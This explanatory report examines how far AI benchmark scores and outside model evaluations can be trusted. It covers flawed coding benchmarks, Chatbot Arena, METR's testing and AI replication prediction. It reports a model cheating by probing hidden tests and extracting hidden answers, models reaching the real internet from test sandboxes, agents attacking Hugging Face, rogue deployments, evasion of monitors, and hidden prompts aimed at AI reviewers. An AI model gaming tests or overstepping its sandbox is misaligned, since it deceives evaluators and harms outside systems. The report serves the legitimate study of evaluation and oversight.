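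Even if all the problems were correct, there would still be some doubt about what a score means, because FrontierMath grades the answer and not the reasoning. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Another mathematician found that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Such shortcuts should concern users who want to know whether a model can prove something new, though they may not bother users who only want answers.

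### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks are often public, which makes them easier to audit but harder to keep out of training data. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. That fix must pass all of a set of automated tests that the model has not seen. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that the rest of the code still works.

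Some of these tasks turned out to be unfair or impossible. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three independently checking each, and in August 2024 released 500 as a "human-validated" set (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Developers soon quoted scores on this set whenever they released a model.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentioned, so a model could repair the fault correctly and still fail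 because it had given the function a different name. In another, the tests covered three faults but the description covered only one.

The 59% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It chose tasks that a model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to be. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full 500. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad repairs, because these usually turn up among the tasks a model passes, which OpenAI did not audit.

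If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score more than about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI grew suspicious when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, which involved the Django software, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not require. While working on the task, the model recalled that Django's developers had added such a parameter in a later version.

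To look for more signs that models had seen the tasks in training, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the solutions and had up to 15 turns to elicit details from each model. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For certain tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the description. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

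This is good evidence that every model tested had been trained on some of the tasks. It is weaker evidence about the scores, because OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model had been trained on or how many points this added. OpenAI did find that models were more likely to solve tasks they had been trained on.

### The replacement and its retraction

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, adopted Pro for its public dashboard, and the Center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* mentions that developers were shifting to it. This shift is a little like the information cascades that Coady described, though the Center did run its own tests of the models.

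The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and did not name a replacement.

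Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower if engineers who knew that the filter had flagged a task were more inclined to find fault with it. OpenAI tried to limit this bias by asking the engineers to form their own view before reading the filter's analysis.

Models can still pass some of the "broken" tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks were outside the 200 that the first review called broken, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete repairs. Models may also have found answers they were not supposed to have. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had dropped Pro in mid-June because some models copied the solution from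 the project's history of changes.

OpenAI had a stake in both benchmarks, since it had produced Verified and recommended Pro, and its own models competed on them. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI published the second audit on 8 July 2026. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.6% on Pro, compared with 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that this gap might help explain the audit's timing. OpenAI's launch page cited Artificial Analysis's coding index instead of Pro. That index no longer included Pro, and Sol led Fable 5 on it by 2.8 points.

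Pro's removal had already helped OpenAI on that index. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another test, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's tool running Claude Opus 4.8. But Artificial Analysis made that decision for its own reason, and the February audit also exposed leakage in OpenAI's own model and faults in a benchmark OpenAI had helped create. The findings are probably sound, but their timing raises the question of whether OpenAI would have looked as hard at a benchmark it was winning. Because Pro's 731 tasks are public, other people can repeat the audit, which they could not do with FrontierMath.

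### One model, several scores

Even a sound set of questions can give very different scores depending on how the evaluator runs the model. A language model needs a surrounding program, often called a harness, that passes it the task, carries out its actions and selects how much of its earlier work remains available to it. This selection matters a great deal in a long task because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

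When OpenAI announced its o3-mini model, it gave two scores on the FrontierMath benchmark, one of 10% or less and the other of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own test gave 11%. Epoch suggests the results may differ because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing for each problem, or ran the models on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of Epoch's 290.

A model can have two very different scores on the same benchmark, both of them accurate. For example, it might solve 60% of the tasks with a harness that the evaluator uses for every model, and 90% with one that its developer designed. The lower score measures how well the model does with the same harness as its competitors, while the higher one measures the model together with its developer's tools. A scientist who will use the model with those tools has reason to care about the higher score. But comparing that score with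 one that another company's model got on the common harness would be misleading, because the difference would partly reflect the harness.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another beats it about 64% of the time.

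Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million of these contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the rating of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the top rating by about 100 points. The team also entered two identical copies of one model on the real site, and the copies' ratings differed by 17 points.

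The advantage comes partly from quality and partly from luck. Some versions are better than others, and a company that releases the best of them has earned its rating. But if a company enters 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating by ten points (one standard deviation), the highest-rated version will look about 20 points better than it is. The same kind of selective reporting can make a pass from a strict evaluator no stronger evidence than a pass from a lenient one.

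LMArena, which runs the site, replied that any provider could submit several versions, and that companies that chose to submit fewer were not treated unfairly. It said it listed ratings only for models available to the public. It also called the simulation unrealistic because it did not properly account for real differences between versions. The objection about real differences is reasonable, and luck matters less as a released model collects new votes. But readers cannot tell how much of a published rating is luck unless they know how many versions the company tried and whether the early votes still count.

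Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received about 30%. Companies can train on this data, and in one experiment doing so more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test scored by another model. LMArena objected that this was not the same as a gain on its leaderboard. In this dispute too, some of the critics were competitors, since several members of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

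### What to find out about a score

The terms of a payment for testing matter as well as its source. The AI company xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4 model on FrontierMath and also supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement, kept the right to publish its findings, and reported that Grok 4 had solved 2% of Tier 4. OpenAI bought the questions themselves, and its deal kept Epoch from disclosing the sponsorship for a time. That arrangement is a much greater threat to a fair test, though Epoch has found no sign that OpenAI misused its access.

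She should also find out which developers had seen the questions. If the benchmark is public, it is safest to assume that all of them had. The publisher of a private benchmark should say exactly which questions and answers each company has, as Epoch eventually did.

Details of the set-up can unintentionally change a score by several points. Grok 4 had network errors or timeouts on eight of its 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch's rule generally gave such problems a zero. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with, because they kept running out, but re-ran only some of the models. A reader comparing an old score with a new one needs to know whether both came from the same set-up.

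The scoring needs an auditor, preferably someone with no model in the competition. Few benchmarks publish an audit that randomly samples both passes and failures. Such an audit is more informative than one of either group alone, because checking passes finds tests that are too lenient and checking failures finds tests that are too strict.

A scientist can avoid many of these problems by testing two or three models on unpublished questions from her own work, but a small test gives imprecise results. If a model answers 21 of 30 questions correctly, its true success rate on similar questions could be between about 52% and 83%. A test of this size can rule out a bad model, but it seldom shows which of two good models is better.

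## Outside testing of the most capable AI models

A scientist can try a chatbot on questions from her own work only after its developer releases it. She also has no practical way to test whether an unreleased model could break into a company's network or do AI research without human help. Developers test for such abilities themselves, and some also let outsiders do so. These outside evaluators are few and often work under confidentiality agreements, so readers of their reports must mostly trust their findings.

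### Who tests the models and who pays

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is probably the best-known outside evaluator. It is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions. Its main concern is whether developers are on track to lose control of these agents. According to METR, its funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, plus a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026, METR announced that it had received funding commitments of about $71 million in six months.

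So no developer pays METR for a verdict. But developers give it a good deal of free access to their models, and one that disliked its findings could stop. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluations, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission. An evaluator can also test a model like ChatGPT without permission, but only after its release and only in the public version.

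The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it does not depend on developers or donors for income, but it still needs developers' cooperation to get access to unreleased models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the institute and its American counterpart with materially improving the security of the company's systems, and recommends that technical teams work closely together. Working closely helps evaluators find faults, but it may also make them reluctant to upset the developers who give them access. The institute is also one of METR's funders and partners, so the two evaluators are not entirely separate.

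Another evaluator, Apollo Research, describes its own rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It hopes that the field will model itself on larger, well-established industries. Those industries are an imperfect model, because in financial auditing, one of the most established, companies pay their own auditors.

### What METR may publish

METR once had no formal arrangements for access, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as piloting "informal" procedures. METR had better terms by early 2026, when it examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents inside their own companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and then a public one that the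 companies had no right to approve.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments hard to shut down. The report's conclusion about rogue deployments must have been unwelcome to the companies, so the arrangement left METR some freedom.

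The companies could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out when it saw that its results would be unfavorable. If one did, the effect would be like a developer having a tool tested five times and publishing only the best result.

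METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that it did not consider solidly defensible or particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the exercise to provide robust accountability.

METR's reviews of other people's work provide better evidence of its independence. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and non-public material supplied by Anthropic, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

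It is less clear who can check METR. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer's secrets, but even most of METR's staff could not review the evidence. Outsiders can repeat some tests once the model is public, but that is too late to inform the decision to release it.

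### Querying a model and looking inside it

The least access a developer can offer is black-box access, in which the tester sends the model requests and sees the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least this much, because the developer's documents and descriptions cannot replace evidence about the particular system. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model, and a tester can easily run thousands of them.

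Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let testers read this text, called the chain of thought. It may reveal that a model got the right answer by a forbidden method or planned to hide something. But the chain of thought is also model output, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer. White-box access also lets testers work with the weights and the calculations inside the network. A developer can also share its training data, code, internal test results, and reports of what went wrong.

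Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who can only send queries will miss too much. One reason is that failures can be very rare among all possible inputs, and a tester with the model's weights can search for them far more efficiently. Suppose a classifier takes in a picture as a million brightness values, and the tester wants to know which small changes would push it towards a wrong answer. With queries alone, she can test one value at a time, which takes about a million queries. With the weights, she can calculate the effect of every value in a single backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as a few queries. Developers use the same calculation in training, but apply it to the weights instead of the picture.

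Testers also need white-box access because a model may have abilities it does not show. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have been trained to refuse. A tester who can only ask it questions can't easily tell which. With white-box access, she can train the model a little further and see whether it stops refusing and gives an accurate answer. This matters most if someone might later steal the weights or if the developer plans to publish them.

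Records help answer questions that are hard to settle by testing the finished model, such as whether the test questions were in the training data. They also show testers where to look. Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box access and access to records allow much closer scrutiny than queries alone. They also conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, because readers can't interpret the result without knowing this.

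Despite their titles, the two papers do not conflict, because queries can be necessary for an audit without being enough for a rigorous one. But deeper access brings a risk of leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises, can reduce the risk. White-box access lets testers run better tests, but a large network is still mostly opaque to them.

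### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given rate of success, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and not how long it takes the model. METR has the model attempt a set of software tasks of different lengths, then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve has the form

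P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These figures give a b of about 0.58, and the curve then predicts success on about a third of 16-hour tasks. So a horizon of nearly five hours does not mean that a scientist can rely on the model to finish a five-hour task.

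For the strongest models, the estimate depends heavily on the few longest tasks. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, so its horizon is 16 hours. If it completed 65% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the same formula would give a horizon of about 150 hours. That 15-point improvement makes the estimate about nine times longer, far beyond the length of any task in the example.

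### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported on its tests of the model. OpenAI had let METR query the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI had also updated its answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. METR therefore had more than black-box access, but it does not mention having access to the weights.

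Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score these attempts.

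| How METR scored a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Each of these methods has a drawback. Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense because Sol did not do the task, but 11.3 hours is too low if Sol could have done it honestly. Counting it as a success credits Sol with programming that it didn't do. Discarding the attempts makes the estimate too high if Sol cheated mostly on tasks that it could not otherwise do, because the tasks that remain are the ones it found easier. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide that its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

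The confidence intervals do not help a reader choose between the rows. The interval of 5 to 40 hours covers only the uncertainty that remains after deciding to count cheating as failure, and both of the other estimates lie outside it. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would have counted as honest success in all three rows. The prompts and the exact wording of the tasks may also have affected how often Sol cheated.

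METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol could do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots; nobody using that scale would try to work out which reading to believe.

METR nevertheless judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because its own measurement had failed, METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but the outside evaluator was partly relying on the developer. METR's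 conclusion is also narrower than that of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which puts Sol below "High", a lower threshold than "Critical". METR's report does not directly support that claim.

METR also disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

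METR could easily have published only the 11.3-hour figure from its standard method, which looked plausible because it was roughly level with the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers could not have known that a different scoring rule gave a figure more than 20 times as high. By Hardwig's standards, METR showed the quality that people most often forget to ask for, awareness of the limits of its own knowledge. However, anyone who needed to know Sol's time horizon still did not have a measurement of it.

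Testing a model's conduct is harder still, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so obvious, and that OpenAI had detected other misbehaviour and told METR about it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, in case they had learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it means that test results, good or bad, show little unless the evaluator knows how the developer trained and monitored the model. METR therefore says that the usual testing before release cannot rule out such evasion without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

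### Anthropic halts its cyber evaluations

A few weeks after the Sol report, outside testing of another company's models stopped for a time. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of tests in which its models tried to break into computer systems. Anthropic later reported that it found signs the same day that Claude might have reached the real internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations. Three models had gained unauthorised access to real systems while working in an outside organisation's test environment. They had been told they had no internet connection, but someone had left one open by mistake. The earliest incident was in April, about three months before the review.

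Then, on 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced at the end of August that outside cyber evaluations had resumed under new conditions. Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

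- By default, the test environment has no internet access, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before starting, the tester has the model try to break out of the environment, under close supervision.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution, since models tend to go looking elsewhere when it has none.
- Each prompt tells the model what it must not touch, and a monitor watches the run and ends it if the model disobeys.

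If a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that goes outside its task.

These precautions are sensible, and the evaluators had shown that they needed some. But they also mean that the company being tested decided when and under what conditions the testing could take place, and those conditions may affect what testers find. A model that has just read "You should not access the internet" may behave better than one that hasn't, and in ordinary use many people will forget to include that instruction.

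Anthropic later acknowledged that its auditing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests for this behaviour. It also planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

### Who should appoint the evaluator?

OpenAI had a more serious incident in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, objected to the limits on what they could look into, saying the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. Fortune itself wanted a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging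 Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has asked for the worst incidents to be investigated, or the investigations reviewed, by independent researchers who could run the models involved and analyse their training data.

One remedy is to put evaluators inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Two shorter visits suggest how this could work. Early in 2026, at the suggestion of an Anthropic employee, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood. Both visits uncovered new vulnerabilities in systems that no outsider could have tested by querying a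 model.

In visits like these, the company decides whom to let in. METR accepts no payment for such work, so its donors cover the costs, and no regulator supervises the arrangement. A permanent presence would be better than a three-week visit because the evaluators could see problems as they arose. But they would also have more to lose by annoying the company, unless it had committed not to remove them.

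Another remedy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

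The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it did not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Each company must therefore find its own auditor and, presumably, pay for it. The board committee is the main safeguard against a company choosing a lenient auditor. Its members are supposed to be independent of the managers, but they still owe their duties to the company, and a report to them need not go to anyone else. METR's agreements with the four companies gave the public more information.

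The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the companies will also have a large say in what counts as passing. Outsiders may find it hard to learn what standard a model has met. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, had reported in August that the US government was not publishing its framework for the most advanced models.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already asked for more. His company had supported bills in several states, including SB 315 in Illinois, but he wrote in 2026 that these were no longer enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his proposal for compulsory tests by qualified third parties, covering cyberattacks,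 biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under the proposal, a government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

Compulsory testing would prevent a developer from refusing an evaluator or quietly dropping out. But neither compulsory testing nor a public register of approved auditors would by itself make the evaluator independent. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, yet they were lenient when the factories hired the auditors. A law would also have to settle who assigns the auditor to the company, where the fee comes from, and who repeats some of the tests.

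## AI systems that evaluate research

Some researchers want AI models to evaluate research, mainly because science produces more papers than people can check. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, notes that the rates at which scientists accepted and completed review requests fell below 50% between 2013 and 2016. Repeating a study to check its findings takes far longer than reviewing the paper. A model could assess thousands of papers in an afternoon, but it would be another opaque tool that somebody has to test.

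### Predicting replication from a paper's text

A finding replicates if scientists repeat the study with new data and get the same result. In the early 2010s, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and judged that 39% had replicated. In *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) used 96 of these studies to train a model that predicts whether a finding will replicate. One version of the model used only a paper's words, another used only its reported statistics, and a third used both.

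The text-based version of the model represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects which words tend to appear near it. It combines the lists for all the words in a paper and learns which combinations are associated with successful replications. The model ignores word order, so it cannot follow an argument or detect that an experiment fails to test its hypothesis.

Yang and his colleagues tested the three versions on 317 other studies in psychology and economics, and the predictions were correct 65% to 78% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many of those 317 studies replicated. Among the psychology studies used for training, someone who always predicted that a study would fail to replicate would have been correct about 61% of the time.

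A stricter test is to publish the predictions before anyone knows the results. Altmejd and colleagues (2019) did this with a different set of models in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, and correctly predicted 15 of 21 results (71%). The sample was small, and since 13 of the 21 studies replicated, predicting success every time would have been right almost as often.

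### The dispute over 14,000 papers

In 2023 Yang's team trained a new model on the text of 388 papers and applied it to the previous two decades of psychology literature. The University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research* describes the resulting predictions for more than 14,000 studies as a possible way to decide which to repeat first.

The Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett and four colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, objected in a letter to the journal. They thought 388 papers were far too few, and warned that such a small sample could make the model look more accurate than it was. The 14,000 papers also came from very different journals and subfields. The model's developers had checked for this problem by training it on one subfield and testing it on another. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting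 scientific replicability*, which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote, argues that this check was too easy because all the training papers had seemed important enough for somebody to repeat, and most came from prestigious journals.

The critics also expected authors to learn to write in whatever style the model scored highly. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) found that the predictions did correlate with language style. It also found duplicate papers in the training data, which can cause data leakage if one copy ends up in the test set.

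Style may still carry information. According to *The Language of Non Replicable Research* (2024), a paper's text helps predict replication even after controlling for the study's design, its authors and other details. Perhaps careful researchers also write differently. But careless researchers can copy their style without improving the experiment, so style might stop predicting replication once careers depended on style.

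The team responded in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023), with a subtitle defending machine learning's "scientific significance and future impact" on the field. AI Snake Oil complains that the reply did not engage with the substance of the letter and mistook a citation of Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology* for a reference to a Jim Crow law, but this is one side's account. The critics' points about sample size and unfamiliar papers are strong regardless of what the reply said. They count most against using the model to make decisions about individual papers, and less against using it as a rough guide to which studies to repeat first, where many more mistakes are tolerable.

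### A larger test

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for a much larger attempt, called SCORE. The New York Times (2026) reports that it began in 2019, involved 865 researchers, and aimed to produce something like a credit score for science. The researchers repeated 164 studies from the social sciences, and about half gave the original result.

Human experts predicted the results of 132 of these replications fairly well. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* gives success rates of 76% and 78% for two ways of collecting their judgements, using the best-performing measure for each. The AI systems did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems that the team had built to predict what human experts would say about a claim. Overall,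 the systems' scores were modestly similar to the experts' scores, but they did not separate the claims that replicated from those that did not. This can happen if a system gives about the right number of high and low scores, but to the wrong papers.

The result is more credible because the people who reported it had built the systems and presumably wanted them to work. It does not show what newer language models can do, since SCORE's systems used other methods, such as simulated betting markets. The Center for Open Science has since run a public competition for automated predictions, and its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* announced the end of the second round.

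### Language models as reviewers

AI conferences have begun to use language models in peer review. At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Nitya Thakkar, James Zou and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a system that advises human reviewers. The system sent reviewers optional suggestions on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews, addressing vague comments, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks.

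Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions. Their reviews grew by an average of 80 words, and researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. Reviewers in the selected group also had longer discussions with authors, probably because of the system, since the group was selected at random. The 80-word average covers only reviewers who chose to revise, who may have been more conscientious to begin with. A more informative review can still be wrong, and these results do not show whether the conference accepted better papers.

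In the first stage of review for its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence supplemented human reviews with one written by a language model. The model gave no score or recommendation, and people made the decisions.

Other systems do give verdicts. Lee describes an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses, scores it and recommends acceptance or rejection. She also describes an earlier model that predicted reviewers' scores from features such as word frequencies, readability and formatting. A model could do well at that task because reviewers respond to good formatting, and a model that imitated reviewers perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Lee therefore separates models that imitate human judgements, which mainly offer consistency, from models that predict an outcome, which ought to be accurate.

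Some authors have already tried to influence AI systems that review papers. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 preprints with hidden text instructing AI reviewers, for example, to give only positive comments.

### Inference by false ascent

Lee mainly worries that scientists will use these tools for unsuitable purposes. Her example is the journal impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited. It began as a way to help librarians decide which journals to buy. People then described it more abstractly as a measure of "scientific impact", and since articles and authors also have scientific impact, they started using it to judge those too. Lee calls this "inference by false ascent", a term she takes from other philosophers of science. Somebody redescribes a measure in more general terms, and the new description seems to justify uses the measure is not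 suited to.

She argues that the same thing happened with the 2020 replication model. Yang's team counted a study as replicated if the people who repeated it said it had replicated, partly because this was the one measure that every replication project reported. Those people nearly always said so when the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. The team then described the model as predicting "replicability" and suggested it could improve confidence in findings. Uzzi later offered the later tool to "scientists, funding agencies, and the general public" in Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”*.

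A failed replication can strengthen the evidence for a finding. Suppose an experiment finds that a treatment raises test scores by 4 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.5. A smaller replication also finds 4 points, but with a standard error of 2.5. An effect usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, and the replication's effect is only 1.6 times, so it fails. But pooling the two studies gives 4 points with a standard error of about 1.3, so the effect is now 3.1 times its standard error, compared with 2.7 for the original alone.

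The Open Science Collaboration reported its results in several ways, and the choice made a large difference:

| Measure of success | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| New result significant, in the same direction | 36% |
| Replication team judged that it replicated | 39% |
| Original effect within the new study's 95% confidence interval | 47% |
| Effect significant when both sets of data are pooled | 68% |

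If these percentages all refer to the same studies, the second and fourth measures must give different results for at least 29% of them. So even a model that perfectly predicted the teams' judgements would match the pooled evidence at most 71% of the time.

Lee points out that pooling is not simply the better measure. Journals prefer significant results, so published effects tend to be too large, and the pooled estimate includes this bias. Scientists who agree on these facts can still disagree about which measure best shows how strongly to believe a claim.

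Lee proposes a norm called Critically Engaged Pragmatism, under which scientific communities should vigorously examine what an AI evaluation tool is for and how reliable it is for that purpose. She adds conditions from the philosopher Helen Longino: public places for criticism, a duty to respond to it, shared standards, and a diversity of critics. Lee admits that meeting these conditions will not settle every dispute. The conditions are also harder to apply to commercial models, because scientists can change the instructions they give such a model but not the model itself.

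Lee thinks an account based only on the share of correct answers will leave out the problem. This seems too strong, since a reliabilist can treat "the team will judge this a success" and "this claim is true" as different predictions with different error rates. But under her norm, people should notice when one has replaced the other.

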